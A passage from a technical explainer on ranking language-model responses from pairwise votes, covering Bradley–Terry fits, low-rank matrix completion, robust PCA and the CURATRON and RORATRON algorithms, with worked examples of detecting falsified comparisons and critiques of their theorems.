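where R is the ratio of the largest w to the smallest, Δ is the permitted error, and the chance of failure is at most n^−γ. Take R = 2, γ = 1 and an error of 1% of the top score. For 100,000 items, the formula gives 5.5, which is more than five times as many pairs as exist. For a million items it gives 0.75. The theorem establishes that the required share eventually falls as n grows, but it says nothing useful about collections of a realistic size. The algorithm may still work well on them. Levy and colleagues applied the noisy version to 7.5 years of international football matches and report that their ranking predicted later results better than FIFA's own.

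### Under Bradley–Terry, n − 1 comparisons are enough

If the data follow Bradley–Terry exactly, adding score differences is a much simpler way to fill the gaps. A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C, so any set of comparisons that links all the responses fixes every score difference. This is why four pairs were enough to fix all five scores in the earlier maximum-likelihood example. Linking n responses takes at least n − 1 pairs. That is 14 of the 105 pairs for the fifteen responses in CURATRON's single-prompt experiment, and 99,999 of about five billion pairs for the 100,000 items in the calculation above.

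Random selection accounts for much of the gap between n − 1 and n log n comparisons. When pairs are chosen at random, it takes about ½ n log n of them before every response is likely to appear in at least one, whatever the ranking method. That is about 20 pairs for fifteen responses and 98 for fifty. A researcher who can choose the pairs avoids these extra comparisons without matrix completion.

General low-rank completion is also noisier than a Bradley–Terry fit when the data follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose each compared pair has 1,000 votes and A–E is missing. Adding the leads for A–B and B–E estimates the lead of A over E with a typical error of 0.17. The equation for tables of matrix rank 2 uses five comparisons, but its typical error is about 0.37 because it multiplies noisy leads together and divides by another. General low-rank completion makes weaker assumptions, so the votes have to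 determine more numbers. For fifteen responses, a Bradley–Terry table has 14 free numbers, while a general mirror-image table of matrix rank 2 has 27.

Collecting more than n − 1 comparisons still helps. Noise accumulates along a long chain of comparisons, and maximum likelihood reduces it by combining all the routes between two responses. Extra comparisons also help against an adversary, because with only n − 1, no other data can contradict a false entry. But on honest data, neither benefit is a reason to prefer general low-rank completion to a Bradley–Terry fit. Low-rank completion is preferable there only if the preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

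### Low-rank preferences that are not Bradley–Terry

The low-rank class also includes the Thurstone model, which replaces Bradley–Terry's logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. In this model, P_ij = Φ(s_i − s_j), where s_i is the score of response i. Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, to each entry of P recovers the matrix of score differences, which has rank 2. The log-odds transform would not recover it exactly, so the choice of link matters.

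The class also includes the blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims, which gives each item separate attacking and defending attributes, so an item can do well against one opponent and badly against another. Niranjan and Rajkumar show that the log-odds matrix has matrix rank 2 when each item has one attribute of each kind. Adding an ordinary score for overall quality can raise the matrix rank to at most 4.

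Four responses, W, X, Y and Z, show where the extra flexibility helps. They sit on a half-circle at 0, 60, 100 and 150 degrees, and the lead of one over another is the sine of the angle between them. The table of leads has matrix rank 2. Each response beats those at larger angles, so the correct order is W, X, Y, Z. The leads are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0.866 | 0.985 | 0.500 |
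| **X** | | 0.643 | 1.000 |
| **Y** | | | 0.766 |

Now suppose raters never compare W with X. Both have been compared with Y and Z, and X has won more votes in total because it beats Z so easily. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks X above W, and more votes on the same pairs would not change that. The equation for matrix rank 2 gives W's missing lead over X as (0.985×1.000 − 0.500×0.643)/0.766 = 0.866, which correctly ranks W first.

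The same flexibility means that a low-rank matrix may not support any ranking. If five responses are spaced evenly around a full circle, with the same rule for leads, each one beats the next two and loses to the other two. The matrix still has rank 2, so completion can predict a missing preference, but every response has two Copeland points and no order is better supported than another. Low rank limits how much information the matrix contains, but a ranking also needs the separate assumption that preferences have no cycles.

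### Completion with item features

Niranjan and Rajkumar reduce the number of comparisons further by using known facts about the items, such as a dish's ingredients or a car's engine type. Each item has d measured features, stored as a column of a table F. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds matrix = Fᵀ M F,

where M is an unknown d × d table that describes how pairs of features affect preferences. Completion now has to estimate M, whose size does not depend on the number of items. The number of pairs needed grows as d² log n. With 1,000 items and five features, and again with a constant of 1, this comes to about 170 pairs.

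That is fewer than the 999 comparisons needed to link 1,000 items, so many items would have none. The model still ranks these items by predicting their positions from their features, and it can add new items in the same way. Niranjan and Rajkumar stress that this does not violate the usual n log n limit on sorting, since the method effectively ranks features. On real preference data, they report good rankings from as few as 10% of the pairs.

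The drawback is that two items with the same features must get the same score. For language-model responses, a few simple features such as length and format would not show whether an answer is right. A text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, would capture more, but a typical one has 768 numbers. The square of 768 is about 590,000, which exceeds the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 responses.

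### Sharing votes across tasks

Low rank has a different use on leaderboards that rank models separately for coding, mathematics, writing and other tasks. Two 2026 papers by the same three researchers arrange the Bradley–Terry scores in a table with one row per task and one column per model. Each vote compares two models on one task, so it gives information about the difference between two scores in the same row. *Low Rank for Rank* assumes that this table has low rank, because a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, affect results on many tasks. Votes on one task then help estimate scores on another.

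The table of each model's score on each task is different from the log-odds matrix of a single ranking, which has matrix rank at most 2 under Bradley–Terry. The connected-graph argument applies to each task separately, and a task with few votes may not link all the models or may link them only through very noisy comparisons. For ten tasks and thirty models, separate Bradley–Terry fits have 290 free parameters, while a score table of matrix rank 3 has 108.

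*Low Rank for Rank* estimates the table in three stages, each using a different third of the votes. The first stage fits a Bradley–Terry model to all tasks at once, with a penalty on the nuclear norm. This makes the average error small but can leave a few scores badly wrong. The second stage therefore holds fixed the abilities that each task draws on and refits each model's few ability numbers by logistic regression, using the first-stage scores for its opponents. The third stage holds the models' abilities fixed and refits each task.

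The theorem bounds the largest error in the table, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/N), where N is the total number of votes and d is the larger of the number of tasks and the number of models. If the bound is ε, the method identifies the top k models exactly on every task where the kth and (k+1)th scores differ by more than 2ε. The conditions include a fixed matrix rank, low incoherence, bounded scores, and votes spread fairly evenly over tasks and model pairs, which real platforms do not ensure.

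Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, aim to estimate particular quantities, such as a model's score in mathematics or its chance of beating a rival, with reliable error margins. Their framework also allows tables with more than two dimensions, for example model by task by language. Their method fits a low-rank table to some of the votes to get a first estimate of the chosen quantity, then uses the remaining votes to correct it. For each remaining vote, it takes the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability and weights it by how informative the comparison is for that quantity. It then adds the average of these weighted differences to the first estimate.

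Both papers test their methods on 81,150 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering thirty models and ten task categories. Both set the matrix rank to 3. The table below compares the methods with separate Bradley–Terry fits for each task. The last two columns show how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, averaged over four quantities.

| Share of votes used | Top-5 error, *Low Rank for Rank* | Top-5 error, separate fits | Standard deviation, *Tensor Completion* | Standard deviation, separate fits |
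|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 2.245 |
| 5% | 0.463 | 0.528 | 0.252 | 0.379 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.203 | 0.298 |
| 20% | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.221 | 0.198 | – | – |

Sharing information across tasks helps when votes are scarce, but it improves the ranking only modestly. With 10% of the Arena votes, the low-rank method has a higher top-5 error than separate fits with 20%, so sharing helps less than doubling the number of votes. Sharing helped much more in a simulation with fifty tasks, fifty models and a score table of matrix rank exactly 5, where the low-rank method had a top-5 error of 0.339 with 8,000 votes and separate fits had 0.360 with 32,000. Arena has fewer tasks, and its score table is only approximately low-rank.

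Separate fits do best with 50% of the votes, but this result is hard to interpret. Nobody knows the true scores on Arena, so both papers use separate fits to all the votes as the reference. This favors separate fits, since a fit to half of the same votes will resemble the reference. The low-rank method also had an advantage, because the researchers chose a matrix rank of 3 by looking at the full-data reference, which someone with only 2% of the votes could not do.

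Separate fits are also a weak baseline when data are very sparse. In a simulation with 200 models, 200 tasks and 60,000 votes, *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* reports a relative error of 0.41 for the low-rank fit and 4.01 for separate fits. With only about 300 votes per task, separate fits were less accurate than a table of zeros, which treats all models as equal and would have a relative error of 1. A fairer test on Arena would include a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all tasks together, which might do well if one general ability explains most of the differences between models.

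The more useful contribution of *Low Rank for Rank* may be its treatment of uncertainty. Its method computes error margins for all the relevant score gaps jointly, then classifies each model as certainly in the top k, certainly outside it, or unresolved. With 20% of the votes, the method certified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model for mathematics in 22% of trials, while separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, and the separate fit gave a slightly narrower range of possible positions. An operator could use the unresolved cases to decide where to collect more votes.

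Both papers assume that every vote is an honest draw from the Bradley–Terry model, and the robustness checks in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* vary the number of votes and the matrix rank but don't add false votes. Because the fit shares information across tasks, false votes for a model on a task with little traffic may raise the estimate of the model's underlying abilities, and therefore its scores on tasks that nobody attacked.

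## How can corrupted comparisons be found and removed?

Unlike missing comparisons, corrupted ones don't leave empty cells, so a researcher has to decide which entries to distrust before repairing the table. The low rank of the log-odds matrix makes this possible, because an uncorrupted entry has to be consistent with the rest of the matrix and a corrupted one usually isn't.

### The triangle test

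In the five-response example, reversing the A–E comparison changes A's lead over E from +4 to −4. Under Bradley–Terry, the leads around any three responses must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the damaged table, A's lead over B is 1, B's lead over E is 3, and E's lead over A is 4, so the leads add up to 8 instead of 0.

Five responses form ten triangles. The sums around the three that contain the A–E pair are off from zero by 8, and the other seven sum to zero. Every other pair lies in at most one failing triangle, so A–E must be the false entry. A's lead over E should be 4, because the other entries give 1 + 3 through B, 2 + 2 through C and 3 + 1 through D.

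The test also works with many false entries, provided no single response has too many of them. Let d be the largest number of altered entries in any row. An honest pair fails a triangle only if at least one of the other two sides is false, which can happen at most 2d times. An altered pair fails every triangle whose other two sides are honest, and there are at least n − 2d of those. If d is below n/4, honest pairs fail fewer than n/2 triangles and altered pairs fail more than n/2, so counting each pair's failures separates the two groups without error. With fifteen responses, this allows three altered entries per response, or up to 22 false pairs out of 105.

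That calculation ignores sampling noise, which keeps the sums around real triangles from being exactly zero. With 1,000 votes per pair, the uncorrupted sum for A, B and E has a typical error of 0.29, so a discrepancy of 8 is obvious. A subtler adversary might change A's lead over B from 1 to −0.2, which is just enough to reverse the preference but shifts the affected sums by only 1.2. For A, B and C, the typical error is about 0.44 with 100 votes per pair and 1.4 with 10, which is large enough to hide the change.

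### When the true scores cannot be recovered

Suppose the adversary wants A, the best response, to look like the worst, with a score of −3 instead of 2. It must then lower A's lead in each of its four comparisons by 5.

If the adversary alters all four, A's leads become −4, −3, −2 and −1. Every triangle adds up to zero and the matrix rank is 2, so the table fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with the wrong scores. The check that Nguyen and colleagues propose, which looks for a matrix rank near 2, would not detect the changes.

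If the adversary alters three of A's comparisons and leaves the honest A–E entry at +4, the result is arguably worse, because all three triangles containing A–E fail and the test flags A's only remaining honest comparison. If the adversary alters two, every comparison involving A fails two triangles, and a score of 2 for A fits the data exactly as well as a score of −3.

For noise-free Bradley–Terry data with n a multiple of four, no method that sees only the table can improve on the triangle test's limit of n/4 altered entries per row. An attack on a single response succeeds once it alters half of that response's comparisons, but an adversary who can attack every response at once needs only n/4 altered entries per row. Split the responses into two equal groups and choose half of the comparisons between the groups, so that each response has n/4 of them. Adding 3 to the first group's lead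 in the chosen comparisons gives the same table as raising that group's true scores by 3 and subtracting 3 from its lead in the other half, so no method can tell from the table which scores are true.

The concentrated attack is also the most natural, because someone who wants a particular response to win has little reason to alter comparisons between other responses. A single trusted comparison between A and any other response would reveal the corruption, but it has to come from outside the table.

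### Robust PCA

The triangle test assumes that leads add up, which is a stricter assumption than low rank. In the earlier half-circle example, W leads X by 0.866, X leads Y by 0.643 and W leads Y by 0.985. The leads around this triangle sum to 0.524 instead of zero, even though all three are honest and the table has matrix rank 2.

Robust principal component analysis (PCA) assumes only low rank. Ordinary PCA finds the low-rank table closest to the data in squared error, so one grossly false entry can distort the whole fit. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) instead split the observed table M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. In surveillance video, for example, with each frame as one column, the unchanging background forms the low-rank part and the people walking past form the sparse part.

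Their method solves

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ Σ |S_ij|, subject to L + S = M,

where ‖L‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of singular values that Gleich and Lim used to fill gaps. The sum of absolute values does the same job for sparsity as the nuclear norm does for rank, since it pushes small entries to zero, and the problem stays convex. The weight λ needs no tuning, because 1/√n works for every n × n table that the theorem covers.

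Candès and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this recovers both parts exactly. The false entries can be any size and can make up a fixed share of the table. The theorem requires L to be incoherent, because a table with a single non-zero entry is both sparse and low-rank and could belong to either part. It also requires the false entries to be at random positions. Candès and colleagues explain that no method can recover a column if the errors cancel out all of it, a case much like the attack on A.

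An adversary doesn't choose positions at random, so the theorem fits accidental errors better than deliberate ones. It also applies only to large tables, because it requires the matrix rank to be at most a constant times n/(μ log² n), where μ comes from a stricter version of incoherence and is near 6 for evenly spaced scores. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, a table of matrix rank 2 would need about 450 responses. In the damaged five-response table, if the program may change only the A–E entry, it raises A's lead over E only from −4 to −1. E still beats A because the nuclear norm also penalises the large lead that A should have.

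### Alternating projections

CURATRON uses a different algorithm, from Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues (2014), in *Non-convex Robust PCA*. It alternates between guessing the false entries and refitting the low-rank table:

1. Move the very large entries of M into S, using a high threshold.
2. Fit the closest table of matrix rank k to M − S, starting with k = 1. This is the new L.
3. Compare M with L. The cells where they differ by more than the current threshold form the new S, and every other cell of S returns to zero.
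4. Lower the threshold and repeat steps 2 and 3. Once the fit has settled, raise k by one, until k reaches the target matrix rank r.

The order matters because false entries would distort a low-rank fit to the raw table. As *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017) explains, once the largest outliers are gone, even a crude fit should be close enough to the truth to reveal smaller ones. Increasing k gradually helps when some singular values of the true table are much smaller than others, since false entries would otherwise swamp the small ones. A Bradley–Terry table has two equal singular values, so the gradual increase helps little there.

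In the damaged example, the algorithm can fit a rank-2 matrix directly, starting with a threshold of 3.5. Only the −4 for A–E exceeds this in absolute value, since the largest honest lead still in the table is 3. The algorithm replaces that entry with zero, and the fit to the resulting table gives A a lead of 0.86 over E. The recorded −4 differs from this fit by 4.86, while no honest entry differs by more than 0.82, so a threshold of 2 again flags only A–E. In the following rounds the fitted lead rises to 1.52, 2.00, 2.36 and 2.64, on its way to 4. The algorithm lowers the threshold gradually because a threshold of 0.5 in the first round would also have flagged four honest pairs.

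These thresholds were chosen by hand. The theorem's formula gives a threshold above 7 for this table, so the algorithm would never flag A–E. In their experiments, Netrapalli and colleagues replaced the formula with a simpler, lower threshold, which they tuned by cross-validation on real data.

Their theorem allows false entries of any size, in any position, as long as no row or column has more than

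n / (512 μ r)

of them. (The paper writes μ² here because it defines μ as the square root of the incoherence used above. Nguyen and colleagues do the same.) Convex methods already had a guarantee of this form, which Netrapalli and colleagues credit to Hsu, Kakade and Zhang. The gain was speed. On a video of an escalator, alternating projections took 63 seconds and a leading convex solver took 1,689. For a few dozen responses, speed hardly matters, and Nguyen and colleagues note that any robust PCA method could take its place.

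Netrapalli and colleagues call their limit tight up to constants. They show that for some tables of matrix rank r, altering a share of each row proportional to 1/r can make part of the table impossible to recover. But the constant matters a great deal. For evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, the theorem allows about n/2,048 altered entries per row, while the triangle count allows n/4. The algorithm can probably handle far more than the theorem guarantees. Netrapalli and colleagues report exact recovery in simulations that included tables with 40% of their entries corrupted, about a thousand times the guaranteed share, although those corruptions were at random positions.

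### RORATRON

RORATRON is the version of CURATRON for complete tables, where raters have compared every pair. Like low-rank pairwise ranking, it converts vote shares to log-odds and then back to probabilities for Copeland ranking, but between the two conversions it runs robust PCA with r = 2 instead of matrix completion.

In Nguyen and colleagues' model, an adversary adds a sparse matrix to the preference matrix, altering at most d entries in any row, with d below n/(512μr). The adversary changes probabilities, while robust PCA works on log-odds. The corruption stays sparse in log-odds because each cell is converted separately, but the size of each change also depends on the starting probability. Lowering a probability from 0.60 to 0.50 reduces the log-odds by 0.41, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.89 reduces them by 2.5.

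Unanimous votes are a more serious problem, because odds of K to 0 have an infinite logarithm and singular value decomposition requires finite entries. The usual remedy is to clip every share to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before the transform, which limits log-odds to about ±4.6.

Clipping also limits the adversary, who can no longer enter a lead of −20. But it distorts honest data when responses differ widely in quality. Suppose the five scores were 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The true leads for A–D, B–E and A–E are 6, 6 and 8, and clipping records all three as 4.6. The sum around the triangle A–C–E then differs from zero by 3.4, even without an adversary. A and E each have two distorted entries out of four, so robust PCA may well treat the honest comparisons as the suspicious ones. Adding half a win to each side has a similar effect, because ten wins out of ten become log-odds of 3.0, whatever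 the true lead is.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 in the CURATRON paper states that, if the adversary stays within the limit on d and raters vote often enough, RORATRON's pair error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 1/n³. In the notation used here, the required number of votes on each pair is

K ≥ 8192 μ² (1 + γ) L² n² (5 log n + log 2) / (ε Δ²).

Here γ is 5, from the guarantee for Copeland ranking, and Δ is the smallest lead between any two responses. L, which earlier meant the low-rank table, is now the steepest slope of the log-odds transform over the relevant range of probabilities. It is about 7.4 when probabilities stay between 0.32 and 0.68, but 112 for the original five-response example, where A beats E 98.2% of the time. The workshop version of the paper printed the bound with μ instead of μ², but Nguyen and colleagues' proof in that version requires μ².

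The proof treats the observed log-odds as the sum of the true low-rank table, the sparse changes and sampling noise. Netrapalli and colleagues' theorem for noisy data then limits how far the recovered table can be from the true one. An error in the recovered table reverses a preference only if it is at least Δ, so a small total error means few wrong winners. The error in the final Copeland ranking is at most 6 times the share of wrong winners.

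Nguyen and colleagues add that their algorithm can identify corrupted comparisons, because every entry it flags is one that the adversary altered. It may still miss small alterations. The guarantee also requires very little noise, with every log-odds entry accurate to within the smallest non-zero singular value divided by 100n. For the fifteen scores in the paper's single-prompt experiment, that tolerance is 0.0022, and reaching it takes around six million votes on each pair.

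### Does the guarantee apply to real collections?

With r = 2, the adversary may alter fewer than n/(1,024μ) entries per row. For evenly spaced scores, μ is just under 2, so allowing even one altered entry per row takes more than about 2,000 responses. The lowest possible μ is 1, which requires half the responses to share one score and the other half to share another, and allowing one altered entry per row still takes more than 1,024 responses. The abstract describes the method as tolerating up to O(n) altered comparisons per response, which is correct as a growth rate, but the constant is at most 1/1,024.

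Within that limit, a developer hardly needs robust PCA to get a good ranking. Each false pair alters one entry in each of two rows, so the share of false pairs is at most d/(n − 1), which is about 0.1% when μ is 1. If there is no sampling noise, plain Copeland ranking on the corrupted table then has a pair error of at most about 0.6%, by the Rajkumar and Agarwal result that gave the factor of 6. For evenly spaced scores it is about 0.3%.

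This also undercuts the paper's Claim 1, that the pair error can be O(1) if nobody filters out the false entries, meaning that it need not shrink as n grows. Nguyen and colleagues support the claim with an adversary who reverses every preference in the table, but their own assumption forbids such an adversary. Their count of the pairs that a permitted adversary can reverse is about twice the one above, and even that count limits Copeland's pair error to less than about 1.2%.

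The number of votes is even further from practice. For the fifteen scores in the single-prompt experiment, μ is 2.1, L is 7.4 and Δ is 0.05. With a permitted pair error of 0.1, the formula gives

K ≥ 8192 × 4.41 × 6 × 55.1 × 225 × 14.2 / (0.1 × 0.0025) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴

votes on each of the 105 pairs. That is roughly two million votes from every person on Earth. The theorem has a second bound for better-behaved noise, which gives 2 × 10¹³. The numbers are so large because the proof assumes the worst at every step, and ends up requiring each vote share to be within 0.0000002 of the true probability.

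At this size the theorem allows no altered entries, so it is fair to compare it with an ordinary method on honest votes. A standard probability bound shows that about 24,500 votes per pair are enough for all 105 majorities to be right with 95% probability. Copeland ranking would then be perfect without filtering. The theorem requires six billion times as many votes and guarantees only that at most a tenth of the pairs are wrong.

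RORATRON may still work on small tables, but the theorem does not cover them, so evidence for using it on fifteen or fifty responses has to come from experiments.

### The printed formula for incoherence

These calculations use the definition of μ because the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give for Bradley–Terry tables, which they credit to Rajkumar and Agarwal, appears to contain a mistake. The formula has a factor of √(n/2), and squaring the formula to match the μ used here makes μ at least n. But by definition, μ is at most n/2 for a table of matrix rank 2. With the printed formula, the limit on d would be below one for every n, so the theorem would never apply to a table with a false entry.

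Working from the definition, the n cancels and the factor becomes √(1/2). In the notation used here, this gives

μ ≤ ½ × (1 + (largest distance from the average score / smallest distance)²).

Even the corrected formula gives only an upper bound, which is sometimes useless. In the five-response example, C's score equals the average, so the smallest distance is zero and the bound is infinite, although the true value is 1.5.

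### Outlier regression on scores

A developer who assumes Bradley–Terry can find false entries more directly. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) extend HodgeRank, the least-squares method behind the row averages used earlier. HodgeRank splits the observed leads into a part that fits a set of scores and a cyclic remainder, which makes triangles fail. Xu and colleagues look for a small set of false entries that would account for the remainder.

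In its basic form, the method gives each comparison its own correction E_ij and solves

minimise ½ Σ (Y_ij − (s_i − s_j) − E_ij)² + λ Σ |E_ij|,

where Y_ij is the observed lead and the s_i are the scores. The penalty keeps most corrections at exactly zero. Statisticians know this kind of penalised regression as the LASSO. It amounts to charging small misfits by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so a wild entry has a limited pull on the scores.

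With a very large λ, every correction is zero and the scores are the ordinary row averages of the damaged table, 0.4 for A and −0.4 for E. The A–E entry then differs from its fitted value by 4.8, and the entries for the six other pairs that involve A or E differ from theirs by 1.6. When λ falls below 4.8, the A–E correction becomes non-zero. All other corrections stay at zero however small λ gets, so the method identifies the false entry exactly.

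The scores are still slightly wrong. For λ below 4.8, A's score is 2 − λ/3 and E's is −2 + λ/3, so λ = 1 gives 1.67 and −1.67. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* lists this bias as one of the method's two weaknesses; the other is the computing time needed to trace the solution over many values of λ. The 2017 paper also suggests correcting the bias by removing the comparisons identified as outliers and fitting the rest by ordinary least squares, which returns the true scores in the example.

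For Bradley–Terry data, this approach estimates fewer parameters than robust PCA, just as a Bradley–Terry fit estimates fewer than general low-rank completion, so more of the data remains for detecting false entries. The approach can also assign a correction to each judgment instead of each averaged cell, though one surprising vote is weak evidence of dishonesty because honest raters also disagree.

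The value of λ determines which attacks go undetected. It has to be larger than the sampling noise, or the method will flag honest comparisons. With 100 votes per pair, the typical error is 0.23 for a lead of 1 and 0.75 for a lead of 4, so λ might need to be around 1.5. An adversary who changes one lead by less than λ will usually go undetected, but in a table of n responses the change moves each of the two scores by only 1/n of its size. Raising one response's lead by the same modest amount in all of its comparisons is more effective, because it moves the response's score by the full amount and leaves no cyclic remainder for the regression to detect.

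## What happens when comparisons are both missing and corrupted?

Missing comparisons make false ones harder to find, because a filter can detect a false comparison only when other comparisons contradict it. In a complete table of fifteen responses, each comparison belongs to 13 triangles. A triangle can be used to check a comparison only if its other two pairs were also judged, so if raters judge a random 40% of the pairs, only about two of the 13 triangles are usable on average.

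When comparisons are missing, an adversary also needs to falsify fewer of them. To move a single response, an adversary needs to alter about half of its comparisons, or about 500 in a complete table of 1,000 responses. If raters judge only n log n pairs, each response has about 14 comparisons, and seven consistent false ones are enough.

### The CURATRON algorithm

CURATRON deals with the gaps first and the false entries second. Nguyen and colleagues give the following steps, with matrix rank r = 2 for Bradley–Terry data:

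1. For each compared pair, calculate the share of votes that i won. Enter 0.5 on the diagonal and for every pair that nobody compared.
2. Fill in the other half of the table, so that each pair's two entries add up to 1.
3. Convert the table to log-odds and run OptSpace, the completion algorithm, on the compared pairs. Call the result R.
4. Run robust PCA on R and keep the low-rank part.
5. Convert it back to probabilities and apply Copeland ranking.

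The 0.5 for an uncompared pair is a placeholder. OptSpace also receives the list of compared pairs, so it does not treat the placeholder as a tied vote.

Step 3 can leave step 4 with nothing to remove. OptSpace returns a table of whatever matrix rank the user requests. If the user requests 2 and passes on the whole output, R already has matrix rank 2, and robust PCA can account for it without treating any entries as false. The filter can work only if the program keeps the recorded values and uses OptSpace just to fill the empty cells, or if it completes the table at a higher matrix rank, but the printed algorithm specifies neither.

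### One false entry becomes two

Even if the program keeps the recorded values, filling in missing comparisons before correcting false ones can spread errors to the filled-in values. In the five-response example, A–E might be reversed, so that A's recorded lead over E is −4, and A–B might be missing. A's true lead over B is 1.

Suppose a least-squares fit of scores fills the gap. The three indirect routes from A to B put A's lead over B at 1 through C, 1 through D, and −4 − 3 = −7 through E. The fit averages the three and enters −1.67. The table now has two false entries instead of one, and both make A look worse than it is.

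OptSpace fits a general table of matrix rank 2 instead of scores, and it fails differently. The equation for such tables gives A a lead over B of 1 when it uses C and D, 5 when it uses C and E, and 17 when it uses D and E. The best overall fit puts this lead at about 9.5. The sign is right, but a filter that starts with the largest entries would flag A–B before A–E. The fit also leaves A–E at −3.96, almost exactly the false value.

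Filtering first avoids both errors. With A–B missing, A–E belongs to two complete triangles, and both fail. No other comparison has more than half of its complete triangles fail. After A–E is removed, the remaining eight comparisons agree perfectly and give leads of 1 for A–B and 4 for A–E.

CURATRON fills in missing entries first because standard robust PCA needs a full table. Nguyen and colleagues point out that missing entries can also be treated as corruptions, which would let RORATRON handle them without a completion step. But this ignores the information about which cells are empty, and each missing entry counts toward the small number of corruptions that RORATRON's theorem allows.

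### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 in the CURATRON paper covers missing and corrupted comparisons together. Let Δ be the smallest gap between any two scores. The theorem has four conditions:

- The true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The compared pairs are a uniformly random selection, and there are at least C₁ n log n of them.
- No corruption changes a probability by more than Δ log n / (C₂ n).
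- Each compared pair has at least K = c n⁴/Δ votes.

CURATRON's pair error is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2/n³. The paper does not give values for the constants C₁, C₂ and c. They presumably depend on ε, because a more accurate ranking should require more data, yet ε does not appear in any of the conditions.

The third condition is a major change from the theorem for complete tables, which limited the number of corruptions in each row but allowed them to be any size.

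### Which adversaries does the theorem cover?

An adversary has to move the closest pair's probability from 1/(1 + e^−Δ) to below one half to reverse it, a change of about Δ/4. If C₂ is 1, the permitted change is Δ log n / n. Both changes are proportional to the gap Δ, so the permitted change is too small whenever n / log n is above 4, which is true from n = 9 onwards. (For a gap as large as 1, the Δ/4 approximation is less accurate, and the permitted change is too small from n = 10 onwards.) Every other pair has a larger gap and is harder to reverse.

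In the paper's single-prompt experiment, n is 15 and the smallest gap is 0.05. The better response in the closest pair wins with probability 0.5125, so an adversary must lower this by 0.0125 to create a tie. The theorem permits a change of 0.009, so if C₂ is at least 1, it covers only adversaries who cannot change the winner of a single comparison.

The true limit is probably much lower. The proof applies the noise limit from Theorem 1, with its division by 100n, to every entry of the completed table. Carrying that factor through the remaining steps gives a C₂ of at least about 100 for fifteen responses. The largest permitted change is then about 0.00009, or less than one vote in ten thousand.

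The proof also needs a stricter condition than the theorem states. The theorem limits the largest change to any probability, while the proof limits the largest singular value of the matrix of changes in log-odds. This singular value is at least as large as the biggest single change in log-odds, and it can be d times as large if every row has d corruptions of equal size. Under the proof's condition, with C₂ at least 1, no permitted corruption reverses a pair, whatever the value of n.

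The proof treats corruption as part of the noise that enters the completion step, and assumes it is small enough that the completed table is still accurate. Robust PCA therefore contributes little to this theorem. The theorem guarantees that completion tolerates slight disturbances, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can find and remove a deliberately reversed comparison.

The number of votes required is also far from practical. With c = 1, ranking fifteen responses with a gap of 0.05 requires about a million votes on each compared pair. The correct figure is probably 20 times as large, because the proof relies on a lemma about sampling noise that requires votes in proportion to 1/Δ² rather than 1/Δ.

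Nguyen and colleagues state openly that the tolerated corruption shrinks roughly as Δ/n, and they list better results for incomplete tables as future work.

### Completing and filtering together

A joint method repeatedly fits a table to the comparisons it currently treats as reliable, then uses the mismatches between the table and the comparisons to select which to use in the next round. It fills in the missing comparisons only at the end.

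In the example with A–E reversed and A–B missing, the first least-squares fit of scores puts A–B at −1.67. The recorded A–E differs from this fit by 4.27, while no other comparison differs by more than 2.13. A joint method therefore sets A–E aside, refits the scores and recovers every lead exactly.

The starting point matters more for a general low-rank fit. The fit to all nine comparisons matches the false A–E almost perfectly. Its largest misfit is the honest comparison C–D, which has a recorded lead of 1 and a fitted lead of 0.18, so a method that began by removing the worst misfit would remove the wrong comparison. With five responses, a general mirror-image table of matrix rank 2 has seven free numbers, only two fewer than the number of comparisons.

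### A convex program for errors and gaps

Chen, Jalali and colleagues (2011), in *Low-rank Matrix Recovery from Errors and Erasures*, handle both problems with a small change to convex robust PCA. They minimise the same expression as Candès and colleagues, with a different weight, but require the low-rank part L and the sparse part S to add up to the data only at the observed entries.

Their main theorem allows a mixture of random and deliberate damage. The program recovers L exactly, with high probability, if the observed share p is at least of order μr log⁶n / n. A constant share of the observed entries can be false, with errors of any size, provided that their positions are random. An adversary can also choose further errors and gaps, up to a limit per row of order

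n p² / (μ r log⁴ n).

When raters judge a tenth of the pairs, this limit is a hundred times smaller than for a complete table.

The theorem also confirms that a method should take into account which cells are empty. Chen, Jalali and colleagues note that filling the gaps with random values and treating them as errors gives a much weaker result. The required share of observed entries becomes the square root of the earlier expression, so a requirement of 1% would become 10%.

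These results describe growth rates for very large tables. If the unspecified constant is 1, r is 2 and μ is 1, its lowest possible value, the required share stays above 100% until there are about 70 million responses. A separate theorem for entirely deliberate damage has explicit constants. It allows at most n/(16μr) errors and gaps combined in any row. When r is 2, that is at most about 3% of the row, so a table with half its pairs missing is far outside the limit.

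### Faster methods

Yi, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Algorithms for Robust PCA via Gradient Descent*, write the low-rank table as UVᵀ, where U and V are n × r tables. Their method first sets aside entries that are among the largest in both their row and their column. It gets a starting U and V from the remaining entries, using the same kind of scaled-up decomposition as OptSpace. Then it repeats three steps:

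1. Compare UVᵀ with the recorded entries, and set aside those whose misfits are among the largest in both their row and their column.
2. Adjust U and V slightly to reduce the squared error on the other recorded entries.
3. Shorten any row of U or V that has become too long, so that no response dominates the table.

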